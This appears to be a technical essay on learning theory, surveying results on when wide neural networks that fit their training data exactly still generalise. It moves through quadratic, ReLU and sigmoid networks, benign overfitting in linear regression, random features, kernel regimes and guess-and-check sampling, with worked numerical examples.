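|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5,151 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 176,851 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4,598,126 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | about 352 billion |

For MNIST images, with 784 pixels, two quadratic layers already require about 16 billion examples.

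These are the numbers of examples needed to rule out every bad interpolator, and a good learning method may need far fewer. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) estimates how the best possible method learns a teacher with two hidden layers whose first layer has a width proportional to d. That method learns nothing until the number of examples is of order d². It then learns the first layer and many features of the second in a single jump, because neither layer can be learned without the other. With one hidden layer, it can learn the strongest features from a number of examples proportional to d. The calculation uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, which the paper checks by simulation. If it is right, depth makes learning harder even for the best method, but the number of examples needed grows much more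 slowly than the d⁴ that the interpolation theorem implies for two quadratic layers.

### Sigmoid and ReLU networks as approximate polynomials

To extend the result to other activations, Emschwiller and colleagues approximate the activation with a polynomial. They assume that the input coordinates are independent and lie between −1 and 1, and that the absolute values of each hidden unit's incoming weights add up to at most 1. Every unit in the first layer then receives a number between −1 and 1, so the polynomial has to be accurate only on that interval. They also assume that the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most 1. In a network with one hidden layer, using a polynomial within η of the activation on that interval therefore changes the output by at most η, regardless of the number of hidden units.

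The degree of the polynomial grows in proportion to 1/η for the ReLU, because polynomials approximate its kink at zero slowly, but only like log(1/η) for the sigmoid.

The proof then fits a polynomial of that degree to the training data by least squares. With enough examples, the fitted polynomial is close to whichever network produced the labels. An interpolating student produces the same labels as the teacher, so the same polynomial is close to both of them, and they must be close to each other. For one hidden layer, the student's test error is at most ε, with high probability, if the number of examples is at least

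2²⁴ · ε⁻⁶ · d^(96M) · C¹⁸

Here M is the degree of a polynomial that approximates the activation to within √ε/4, and C is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the input distribution and on M. With L hidden layers, the approximation accuracy becomes √ε/(4L) and the exponent becomes 96M^L. Up to constants, the exponents of d are as follows.

| Activation | One hidden layer | L hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
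| ReLU | 1/√ε | (L/√ε)^L |
| Sigmoid | log(1/ε) | (log(L/ε))^L |

The paper's introduction gives the one-layer ReLU exponent as 1/ε in one place and 1/√ε in another. The theorem supports 1/√ε.

Suppose d = 100 and we want a test error of 0.01 from a ReLU student with one hidden layer. The polynomial must be within 0.025 of the ReLU, which takes degree 6, so the formula requires more than 10¹¹⁷¹ examples. A polynomial of degree 6 in 100 variables has only about 1.7 billion coefficients, so nearly all of that number comes from loose estimates in the proof. But the number of coefficients also grows quickly as the target error shrinks. For a test error of 0.0001, the degree is nearly 60 and the polynomial has more than 10⁴³ coefficients.

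This weakens the case for using polynomial regression to measure a network's complexity. A quadratic network has a fixed number of polynomial coefficients, but the number needed to approximate a ReLU network grows without limit as the required accuracy increases.

For the sigmoid, the assumed weight limits keep a one-layer network of any width within 0.005 of a linear function with 101 coefficients, because the sigmoid itself lies within 0.005 of a straight line between −1 and 1. The formula still requires more than 10²¹¹ examples for a test error of 0.01.

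The theorem for polynomial activations puts no limit on the weights, which supports Emschwiller and colleagues' case against explanations based on small weights. For the ReLU, the theorem requires the output weights to be small and does not explain why training would make them so.

### Do low-degree polynomials work on images?

Emschwiller and colleagues also tested polynomials of degree two on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. They fitted one regression for each of the ten classes and predicted the class with the largest output. Using every product of two pixels would have required 307,720 features, so they kept only products of pixels that fit inside a 3-by-3 window, which left 18,740. They fitted the model to 50 random batches of 1,000 images and averaged the coefficients. For comparison, they trained a network with two convolutional layers for about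 the same time, roughly 27 minutes.

| Accuracy on new images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Degree-two regression | 95.94% | 87.11% |
| Convolutional network | 99.03% | 90.80% |
| Best published result they cite | 99.79% | 96.35% |

The regression made about four times as many errors as the convolutional network on MNIST, and 40% more on Fashion-MNIST. It held up better than the network on test images with strong random noise added to every pixel.

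The experiment shows that products of neighbouring pixels carry much of the information in these images, but it does not test the theorem. Each batch has 1,000 examples for 18,740 coefficients, so many sets of coefficients fit it equally well, and the accuracy depends on which one the solver returns. Emschwiller's MIT thesis, *Understanding neural network sample complexity*, gives more direct evidence that networks behave like polynomial regressions. Emschwiller reports that stochastic gradient descent brought the networks' weights to the optimal polynomial-regression weights.

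### A wide ReLU network that fits the data and predicts badly

The limit on the output weights is not just a convenience of the proof. Suppose a ReLU teacher has labelled n random inputs. For each input, compute the ratio x₂/x₁ of its first two coordinates. Let p and q be two neighbouring ratios in the sorted list, let r be their midpoint, and define

b(x) = |x₂ − px₁| + |x₂ − qx₁| − 2|x₂ − rx₁|

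If x₂/x₁ is not between p and q, the expressions inside the first two absolute values do not have opposite signs, so those two terms add up to 2|x₂ − rx₁| and b(x) is zero. If the ratio is between p and q, b(x) is positive and rises to (q − p)|x₁| at the midpoint. No training input has a ratio strictly between p and q, so b is zero on all the training data.

Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), six hidden units can compute b. Adding c times b to the teacher gives a student that fits every training label. Its test error is proportional to c², so we can make the error as large as we like by increasing c.

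That student is wrong only on the few inputs whose ratio falls in the chosen gap. Adding a similar term for every gap makes it wrong almost everywhere, and this takes fewer than 4n additional units because neighbouring gaps share units. With 1,000 examples, a student about 4,000 units wider than the teacher can then fit all the labels and be wrong on about 99.8% of new inputs. More data does not rule out this failure, because a wider student can do the same with the new gaps. In the quadratic case, by contrast, widening beyond d units adds no new function that fits the training data.

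The construction needs very large output weights of both signs. To produce an error of about |x₁| at the middle of a gap, c must be about 1/(q − p). For 1,000 inputs with coordinates spread evenly between −1 and 1, the absolute values of the added output weights add up to more than a million, while the theorem allows a total of at most 1.

Large output weights do not by themselves make a network predict badly. Emschwiller and colleagues add pairs of identical units whose output weights, ν and −ν, cancel. The sum of the absolute output weights grows without limit, but the function stays the same.

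### When fitting the data limits the output weights

Both constructions rely on cancellation between positive and negative output weights. If no output weight is negative, fitting the data can be enough to keep the weights small. Emschwiller and colleagues proved this for one hidden layer, but for ReLU units with d-dimensional inputs, their theorem requires more than d^(3d) examples, or 10³⁰ when d is 10. It then bounds the sum of the output weights by 4d² times the teacher's sum.

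Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2021), in *Self-Regularity of Non-Negative Output Weights for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, reduced the requirement for ReLU networks to about d log d examples and proved a bound that no longer depends on d. They call the effect self-regularity. We can assume every hidden weight vector has length 1, because with ReLU units any scale can move to the output weight. For standard Gaussian inputs, each unit then outputs about 0.4 on average. The output weights are non-negative, so the units' average contributions don't cancel, and the network's average output is about 0.4 times the sum of its output weights. A network that fits the labels must have an average output near the average label, which limits the sum. For the same reason, the average label closely constrains the trace of S in a quadratic network.

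The rest of the proof shows that about d log d examples are enough to keep the average over the training inputs well above zero for every weight vector at once. If the training error is δ² and the average absolute label is M, the output weights of a ReLU network of any width add up to at most about 10(δ + 2M). Similar bounds hold for sigmoid units and for units that output 0 or 1.

A cap on the output weights also caps capacity. Earlier work by Bartlett bounded the fat-shattering dimension of such networks, a version of the pseudodimension that counts an output only if it clears its threshold by a set margin. The bound depends on d and on the sum of the output weights, but not on the number of hidden units. Using it, Gamarnik and colleagues showed that the test error exceeds the training error by at most any chosen amount α once the number of examples is of the following order:

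| Activation | Examples, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Step (0 or 1) | d (log d)² |
| Sigmoid, with hidden weights at most polynomial in d | d (log d)² |
| ReLU | d⁶ (log d)³ |

Here the exponent does not grow as the target error shrinks. The theorem also does not assume a teacher, allows noisy labels if they are bounded, and covers networks whose training error is small but not zero. The constants are still enormous. For a sigmoid network with d = 100, labels of size at most 1 and α = 0.1, one condition requires about 10²¹ examples times an unspecified constant.

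Non-negative output weights also severely restrict what a network can represent. A one-layer ReLU network with such weights can compute only convex functions, such as bowls and planes, which excludes any function with an isolated peak. Trained ReLU networks normally have output weights of both signs.

The argument also does not extend directly to deeper networks. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers, positive and negative internal weights can cancel so that the units of a middle layer output values close to zero. The output weights can then be huge while the predictions stay moderate. Gamarnik and colleagues conclude that a version for deeper networks would need much stricter conditions on the internal weights, but they leave open what those conditions are.

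### Teachers built from other even functions

Some of the finer results on quadratic networks extend further than the theorem about every interpolator. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, studied teachers of the form

a₁g₁(w₁·x) + a₂g₂(w₂·x) + …

where the directions w_j are perpendicular and the coefficient a_j shrinks like j^(−γ), as the eigenvalues do in the power-law teacher of the previous section. Each g_j can be any even function that does not grow too fast and has some overlap with the centred square, meaning that the average of g_j(z)(z² − 1) over a standard Gaussian z is not zero. The absolute value |z| qualifies.

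For noisy labels, Gaussian inputs and γ above ½, they proved that the lowest possible error in recovering the directions is of order (d/n)^(1−1/2γ) until the method has found them all. The best rate for quadratic teachers is the same, so the rate does not require a quadratic activation. The j-th direction becomes detectable with about j^(2γ)·d examples.

They also proved that a two-layer network with an ordinary activation, such as the sigmoid, can reach this rate at any sufficiently large width. The training procedure uses half the data to find the directions. It sums the matrices xxᵀ, each weighted by a bounded, increasing function of its label, and keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are well separated from the rest. The hidden weights are random combinations of these directions, and ridge regression on the other half of the data sets the output weights.

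The theorem shows that extra width is harmless for this procedure, but it does not show this for interpolators. The required width depends on the ratio n/d, not on d separately, so in the limit of large d there are far more examples than output weights, and the network does not fit the label noise.

The rate does change when g has no overlap with the centred square, as with the fourth Hermite polynomial, z⁴ − 6z² + 3. For most such functions, the best of a broad class of iterative algorithms needs about j^(4γ)·d examples to detect the j-th direction. With γ = 1, the tenth direction needs about 10,000d examples instead of 100d. Ignoring constants, the error at 10,000d examples is about 0.1 instead of 0.01. Defilippis and colleagues expect that a method with unlimited computing time would avoid this slower rate.

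### A single attention head

The attention head is the modern component most similar to the quadratic network. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) analyses a head that takes a short sequence of T tokens, each a list of d numbers. The head scores tokens x_a and x_b by x_aᵀSx_b, where S is the product of a single trained weight matrix and its transpose. Practical heads usually have two different matrices, the query and key matrices. A fixed function, the softmax, then turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

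The softmax is not a polynomial, but it has no trainable weights and acts on scores that are linear in S. As in a quadratic network, the only effect of the head's width is therefore to limit the rank of S, and weight decay penalises the nuclear norm of S.

The similarity extends to the sample sizes. A sequence of T tokens has T(T + 1)/2 different scores, and the softmax output determines them up to a shared additive constant. Each noiseless example therefore gives T(T + 1)/2 − 1 linear equations in S, while an example for a quadratic network gives one. Boncoraglio and colleagues derive a recovery threshold that is exactly the quadratic one divided by T(T + 1)/2 − 1. For d = 1,000 and a teacher of rank 200, the smallest-norm interpolator recovers the teacher from about 127,800 sequences of two tokens or about 4,700 sequences of ten, compared with 255,600 examples for the quadratic network.

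Once the width is at least the rank of the solution, further width changes neither the training error nor the test error, with or without label noise. In simulations with d = 100 and noisy labels, attention heads of width 75 and 100 trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, closely matched the predicted errors. With weak weight decay, test error peaks near the largest number of examples the head can fit. The match in scaling laws mentioned earlier comes from the same analysis. Girardin and colleagues expect their results for narrower quadratic networks to carry over to attention heads.

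Boncoraglio and colleagues give only a proof sketch. They assume independent Gaussian tokens and a teacher that is a single attention head, and they treat any more complicated dependence in the data as noise. A language model stacks many heads and alternates them with layers that have non-polynomial activations, and the limit on useful width does not apply to those layers.

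## Why else might wide interpolating networks generalise?

The theorems that hold for every interpolator cover networks with polynomial activations and networks whose output weights stay small. Outside those limits, a wide ReLU network can fit all its labels and still be wrong almost everywhere. To explain why such networks usually predict well, a theory has to identify which interpolator training finds, show that bad interpolators are rare, or show that the network learns what it needs before it fits every label. Theories of all three kinds exist, but they make different assumptions about label noise, and width plays no role in some of them.

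### Label noise spread over many weak directions

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, ask when a linear model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible, which they call benign overfitting. Their model has more coefficients than examples, so many choices of coefficients fit the labels exactly. They study only the choice with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

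The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. List the variances along the principal directions of the data from largest to smallest and leave out the k largest. Let s be the sum of those that remain, q the sum of their squares, and λ the largest of them. The two effective ranks are

r_k = s/λ and R_k = s²/q

If all the remaining variances are equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If a few variances dominate, both are much smaller. Now let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Label noise of variance v then adds to the test error an amount of order

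v · (k*/n + n/R), where R is R_k at k = k*

Bartlett and colleagues prove that this is both an upper and a lower bound, up to constants. The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n examples, and n/R is the error from fitting the noise with all the other directions.

Suppose there are n = 1,000 examples, and the inputs have 10 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001. The variances of the weak directions add up to 10. For k below 10, r_k is at most 20, far less than n. At k = 10, both effective ranks are 100,000. So k* is 10, and the noise adds about v(0.01 + 0.01) to the test error, or 2% of the noise variance, although the model fits every noisy label exactly.

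The weak part of each input has a squared length of about 10, while the weak parts of two different inputs have a dot product of about 0.03. The model can therefore raise its prediction at one training input by that input's label error e by adding e/10 times the input's weak part to its coefficients, which hardly changes its predictions elsewhere. On a new input, the 1,000 small corrections add up to a random error of variance 0.01v. The ten useful coefficients shrink by about 1%, so the model keeps nearly all of the signal.

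With only 2,000 weak directions of variance 0.005, the total weak variance is the same, but n/R rises to 0.5 and the noise substantially harms generalisation. Benign overfitting therefore needs far more weak directions than examples, and the total variance of those directions must be small compared with n, or the model loses the signal.

Quadratic networks have the same tension between spreading out noise and recovering the signal. In the earlier worked case, with d = 10,000 and a million noisy examples, the smallest-norm interpolator had an error of about 0.16, most of it from noise. Linear regression on all the products x_ax_b would spread the noise over some 50 million equal directions, so the noise would add only about 0.02 to the error. But r_0 would also be 50 million, and the smallest-sum-of-squares fit would recover only about 2% of the teacher's matrix. The quadratic network has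 more error from noise but learns the signal, because weight decay on W penalises the trace of S instead of the squares of its entries.

The linear regression result explains how a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still generalise, but it doesn't show what happens when hidden units are added. In linear regression the number of coefficients equals the number of input coordinates, so widening the model means changing the data.

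### Where overfitting stays harmful

Proofs of benign overfitting for trained two-layer networks mostly assume inputs of very high dimension. Earlier proofs required the input dimension d to be at least about n² log n for n training examples, which is 6.9 million coordinates for 1,000 examples, so that the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) lowers this requirement to a constant times n. It covers classifiers whose hidden units multiply negative numbers by a constant instead of replacing them with zero, and whose output weights stay fixed. The argument works for any training method that approximately maximises the margin, which is how far the training example closest to being misclassified lies on the correct side, for weights of a given size. It still requires that a flat boundary can separate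 the two classes in the training set. The paper also gives conditions under which the same networks overfit harmfully.

When the input dimension stays fixed, label noise can cause harm that more examples don't remove. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved this for smooth functions that fit noisy labels exactly, measuring smoothness by a norm that adds up the sizes of a function's derivatives up to some order. For a range of such norms, every interpolator whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible has an error that stays above a positive constant, however many examples there are.

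The reason is geometric:

- Each of n points spread over a fixed region has a neighbourhood of volume about 1/n to itself.
- A function that places one smooth bump on each point fits all the labels, so the smallest possible norm is no larger than the norm of that function.
- An interpolator with a norm near the minimum cannot bend sharply enough to leave a noisy label and return to the truth at once. It is wrong over a constant fraction of that point's neighbourhood.
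- A constant share of the points have noisy labels, so the wrong regions together fill a constant share of the space.

The lower bound on error falls quickly for less smooth interpolators. With 10-dimensional inputs, six derivatives and a norm built from squares, the bound is about a thousand times smaller for an interpolator with twice the minimum norm than for one at the minimum, though the actual error may be no smaller.

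The theorem is about functions, so it holds for any network that computes them, whatever its width. Karhadkar and colleagues also review results on two-layer networks that are consistent with it. For labels that are constant apart from random flips, Kornowski and colleagues found benign overfitting when d exceeds about n² log n. In one dimension they found only "tempered" overfitting, meaning that the error stays moderate but doesn't vanish. Joshi and colleagues found that smallest-norm networks with a single input and noisy labels overfit in a tempered way when error is measured by absolute differences, but catastrophically when it is measured by squared differences.

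Ordinary image data falls between the settings these theorems cover. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so its dimension is far below its sample size, but the sample may still be too small for a bound that assumes unlimited data in fixed dimension.

### Random hidden weights

Studying the effect of width requires a model in which the number of units can change while the data stay the same. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the exact test error of such a model, the network with random hidden weights in which Belkin and colleagues had seen double descent. Training fits only the output weights, with a ridge penalty on their squares. The formulas hold in the limit where the numbers of units, examples and input coordinates all grow in proportion.

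As the penalty shrinks to zero, the error diverges when the number of random units equals n and falls steadily beyond that. Both the bias and the variance diverge at this peak, which appears even with exact labels. In the quadratic model of Girardin and colleagues, only noisy labels produce a peak. That peak is near n/d units rather than at n, because each quadratic unit has d trainable weights and each random unit has one.

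For any fixed penalty, the lowest error occurs at infinite width. Tuning the penalty separately at each width removes the peak, so the error only falls as the network widens. When the signal-to-noise ratio is above a critical value, the best penalty is vanishingly small, so a very wide network that nearly interpolates is optimal. Below that value, some penalty helps.

A vanishing ridge penalty can be optimal because the activation itself has a similar effect. For a standard Gaussian z, ReLU(z) has variance 0.341, of which 0.25 comes from its linear part, z/2, and 0.091 from the rest. In high dimensions, that remainder is almost uncorrelated between two different inputs. When one compares inputs by their hidden outputs, the remainder therefore adds about 0.091 to each input's similarity with itself and almost nothing to its similarity with others, as a ridge penalty would. Mei and Montanari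 call this self-induced regularisation and note that the intuition becomes accurate only when there are many more units than input coordinates. The 100,000 weak directions in the linear example had the same regularising effect.

*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025) extends this work by training the same model on the target's gradient as well as its values. When each example supplies k components of the gradient, the interpolation threshold moves from n units to (k + 1)n. If the data are noisy, but not too noisy, the lowest error again occurs in networks with more units than this threshold.

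### Training the hidden weights instead

The peak at n units depends on which weights training changes. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compared training only the first layer with training only the second, for a linear teacher with noisy labels and a student trained without a penalty. Their formulas are simplest when the student's activation is also linear. The table applies them to 1,000 examples with 2,000 input coordinates, a signal of variance 1 and noise of variance 1/16. A student that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

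| Hidden units | Error, output weights trained | Error, hidden weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| 900 | 6.06 | 0.56 |
| 1,100 | 6.19 | 0.56 |
| 2,000 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

When training changes the hidden weights and leaves the output weights fixed, width affects how quickly the network reaches its solution but not which solution it reaches. The network computes β·x, where β is the sum of the hidden weight vectors w_j, each multiplied by its output weight a_j. Under gradient flow, each w_j moves at a rate of a_j times the negative gradient of the loss with respect to β. So β follows the same path as in ordinary linear regression, with its speed multiplied by the sum of the a_j². If β starts at zero, it ends at the smallest-norm coefficients that fit the data.

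Ba and colleagues proved that networks with smooth, increasing activations such as the sigmoid have the same error at every width if the hidden weights start very close to zero. A larger starting scale leads to a different solution, which behaves like a kernel method, but its error does not depend on width either. In both cases, the error still peaks as the number of examples varies. With noisy labels and a start near zero, it diverges when n equals d.

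They conclude that earlier models of double descent may not describe how people train two-layer networks. That holds for their setting, but the quadratic case shows that test error can also peak as width grows when the hidden weights are trained. The difference comes from the range of widths. They let the width, the sample size and the input dimension grow together, so a nonlinear student always has far more hidden weights than examples. In the table, n/d is one half, so even a single hidden unit has more weights than there are examples. A peak near n/d units would fall below the smallest width in such a sweep.

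### Networks that behave like kernels

In a very wide network, training may change the output a great deal while moving each weight only slightly. If so, the output is close to its starting value plus the sum of each weight's change times the output's initial slope with respect to that weight. This is linear in the changes, so training amounts to linear regression with the initial slopes as fixed features. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime, or lazy training.

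Early guarantees in this regime required a width that grew as a power of n. In *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023) showed that a much smaller width is enough for classification without label noise. They use gradient descent to train the hidden weights of a two-layer network with a smooth activation. If a weighted sum of the slopes can separate the two classes by a positive margin, a width of order log⁴ n and about n steps are enough for a test loss of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. Their more general bounds do not use the linear approximation and require only that some weights close to the start fit the data.

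Width helps in their proof by making the training loss nearly convex. The most negative curvature of the loss is at most, in magnitude, a constant times the loss divided by √m, where m is the width. This bound shrinks as the network gets wider and as training lowers the loss, so gradient descent behaves much as it would on a convex problem.

The required width is large, though. If the distance from the starting weights is log T after T steps, and every other constant in the theorem is 1, then training on 50,000 examples for as many steps requires a width of about 56 million. The theorem then guarantees a gap between training and test loss of at most about 0.06. Adding more units beyond that width doesn't change the guarantee. The theorem applies only to the network that gradient descent reaches, and other interpolators may be much worse.

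The kernel regime has a known weakness on quadratic targets. Mei and Montanari report a theorem of Ghorbani and colleagues that a random-features model of unlimited width can learn only the linear part of the true function if the number of examples grows faster than d but slower than d². A centred quadratic teacher has no linear part, so the kernel does no better than always predicting the average.

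A short calculation gives the same limit for a quadratic student. When the starting weights W₀ are wide and random, W₀ᵀW₀ is close to a multiple of the identity. With the starting network's output subtracted, the smallest weight update that changes S by a matrix A has a squared size proportional to the sum of A's squared entries. Lazy training therefore picks the fit that minimises this sum, and minimising it does not favour low rank. With 1,000 inputs and a teacher with ten centred units, 23,100 examples determine fewer than 5% of the 500,500 directions in which S can change, and the error stays near 95% of a constant predictor's. The smallest-norm quadratic network recovers the same teacher exactly from about that many examples.

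Both networks are wide and both interpolate. What separates them is whether training lets the hidden weights move far from where they began.

### Drawing interpolators at random

"Guess and check" draws whole networks at random until one classifies every training example correctly, so any generalisation can't be credited to the training algorithm. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) analyses this procedure for two-class classifiers, with noiseless labels from a narrow teacher network. Each weight is drawn uniformly from Q values, including zero.

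Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn network computes the teacher's function exactly. Finding a network that fits the training data takes about 1/p draws at most, so the procedure in effect chooses among 1/p functions picked before seeing the data. A function that is wrong on at least a share ε of new inputs classifies n examples correctly with probability at most e^(−εn). Once n is somewhat above log(1/p)/ε, none of these bad functions is likely to fit all n examples, so the amount of data needed depends on how small p is.

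A student of width m copies a teacher of width m* if m* of its units match the teacher's and the output weight of every other unit is zero. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything. Each unneeded unit therefore costs one factor of Q, not one factor for each of its d incoming weights. For a plain two-layer network, with a trainable constant at each unit, this gives

log(1/p) ≤ (m*d + m* + m + 1) log Q

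With d = 100, a teacher of width 5 and weights with 256 possible values, a student of width 1,000 needs about 84,000 examples to have an error of at most 10% with 95% probability. Counting all the student's parameters would give about 5.7 million. At width 10,000 the bound is about 583,000 examples, so extra width raises the bound, but by far less than it would raise one based on counting parameters. The theorem covers any activation that is zero at zero, which includes the ReLU and the square.

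In deeper plain networks, an unneeded unit must have a zero weight to every teacher unit in the next layer, so extra width lowers the chance that a random network matches the teacher more than it does with one hidden layer. Buzaglo and colleagues show that giving each unit its own trainable scale limits this reduction to two factors of Q per student unit, because a single zero can switch the unit off. With one hidden layer, the scale doesn't help.

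The theorem also limits how common bad interpolators are. In the example with 1,000 units and 100,000 examples, networks with an error above 10% almost always make up less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of all the weight settings that fit. Wide ReLU networks that fit everything and predict badly exist, but a narrow teacher makes them extremely rare under this way of drawing weights. At width 2,000, 100,000 examples are no longer enough for the theorem to guarantee anything.

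Nobody knows whether real tasks have narrow teachers. For ImageNet, Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match the error of a ResNet18 if a teacher with an eighth of its channels, or about 241,000 parameters, labelled the images correctly. They cannot check whether such a teacher exists. A version of the bound for continuous weights needs a margin between the data and the teacher's boundaries, and for Gaussian inputs they measured margins too small to improve on the bound for discrete weights.

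### When typical interpolators fail

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved the opposite for a problem close to the quadratic one. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from fewer linear measurements than it has entries, by writing it as a product of weight matrices. They draw the weights at random until the product fits the measurements to within a set tolerance. As the width grows, the chance that this product is close to the true matrix approaches the chance for a product drawn at random without using the measurements.

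With two factors, each entry of the product is a sum over the hidden units of independent random terms. When there are many units, the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, and the bias toward low rank found in narrow products disappears. Conditioning on the measured directions then leaves the unmeasured ones as random as before. For Gaussian weights, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks like one over the square root of the width.

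In their experiments, the task was to recover a 5-by-5 matrix of rank one from 15 measurements, which leave ten directions undetermined. The performance of guess and check fell to chance level as width increased, while gradient descent from small weights did well at every width for the linear and tanh activations. Increasing depth improved guess and check. A product of many random square matrices is nearly of rank one, so deep linear networks are biased towards such matrices. Alexander and colleagues proved that when the true matrix has rank one, guess and check generalises as well as one could want as depth grows.

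The two theories of typical interpolators do not contradict each other. The bound of Buzaglo and colleagues also becomes useless if the width grows while the number of examples stays the same. The weights in their theory have a real chance of being exactly zero, so whole units can switch off, whereas a Gaussian weight is never exactly zero. The theorem about matrix products does not strictly apply to the matrix S = WᵀW of a quadratic network, because both factors come from the same W. The theorem also requires an activation with σ(−z) = −σ(z) and a fixed tolerance for the training error.

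Experiments on small networks have given conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalised as well as gradient descent and improved with width. Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in that comparison, and in their own runs width helped gradient descent but not guess and check. Such experiments can use only a few dozen training examples, because random guesses almost never fit a larger set.

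### Learning before overfitting

A network can also be useful without its final, interpolating state being any good. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, followed gradient flow on noisy labels that depend on a single direction of the input. Their network divides its output by m and trains both layers. Its output weights start at ordinary size. They let n, m and d grow with n/(md) held constant, and found three stages:

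- Over times of order 1, the network finds the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together, and in favourable cases the test error reaches the lowest value possible.
- Up to times of order m, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly level.
- From times of order m, the output weights grow to a size of order √m, the training error goes to zero and the test error climbs. The hidden weights turn away from the direction they had found, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning.

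The delay comes from the size of the output weights. A 1996 theorem by Bartlett shows that a network of this form can fit noise of standard deviation τ only if its average output weight is at least of order τ√(n/d). With n/(md) = 0.3 and τ = 0.3, this is about 1.6 for 100 hidden units and 16 for 10,000, ignoring the constant. Gradient flow changes each output weight slowly, so the weights in a larger network take longer to reach the required size. If the output weights start at order √m instead, the network skips most of the useful learning and behaves like a kernel method from the beginning.

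Most of this depends on replacing the network's errors with Gaussian random functions, although simulations of real networks with 200 inputs agree well. Montanari and Urbani prove a weaker version, in which the gap between training and test error stays small for training times well below m^(1/4). Quadratic networks show the same rise in test error late in training when they are trained on noisy labels.

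In this result, larger networks overfit later, but only because the data grow with the network. At constant n/(md), doubling the width also doubles the number of examples. The result doesn't show what happens when a network gets wider and the data stay the same.

Evidence from diffusion models suggests that extra width can shorten the useful period of training, before a model memorises its data. Diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise from corrupted training examples, and a model that fits its training objective perfectly can reproduce only the training set. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), models of several widths all generated valid new samples before they began to memorise. But the model of width 4,096 had memorised more than 95% of individual data points within 4,000 passes through the data, while the model of width 256 had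 barely reached 10% after 100,000.

*First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) reviews two studies, by Bonnaire and colleagues and by Favero and colleagues, which both found that the window between learning and memorising widens as the number of training points n grows, so stopping early is enough to avoid memorisation. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) derives that diffusion models in the kernel regime learn the main directions of the data in a time of order d and fit individual training points in a time of order n. Models with more strongly nonlinear kernels fit individual points sooner.

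### The settings side by side

| Setting | Label noise | Which network | Effect of extra width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, examples above the uniqueness threshold | None | Every interpolator | None; only the teacher's function fits |
| Quadratic, fewer examples or noisy labels | Allowed | Smallest-norm interpolator | With noise, lowers the error after interpolation, then has no effect |
| Linear regression (Bartlett and colleagues) | Yes | Smallest-norm interpolator | No separate width; many weak input directions make noise harmless |
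| Smooth functions in fixed dimension (Karhadkar and colleagues) | Yes | Every interpolator near the smallest norm | No width; harm persists as data grow |
| Random hidden weights (Mei and Montanari) | Allowed | Limit of a vanishing ridge penalty | Peak at n units, then the error falls |
| Hidden weights trained, linear teacher (Ba and colleagues) | Yes | The one gradient flow reaches | None |
| Wide classifiers near a kernel (Taheri and Thrampoulidis) | None | The one gradient descent reaches | Harmless above order log⁴ n units |
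| Guess and check, narrow teacher (Buzaglo and colleagues) | None | Typical interpolator | Needs somewhat more examples |
| Guess and check, matrix products (Alexander and colleagues) | None | Typical near-interpolator | Accuracy falls to chance |
| Gradient flow over time (Montanari and Urbani) | Yes | Good early network, poor final interpolator | Delays overfitting if n/(md) stays constant |
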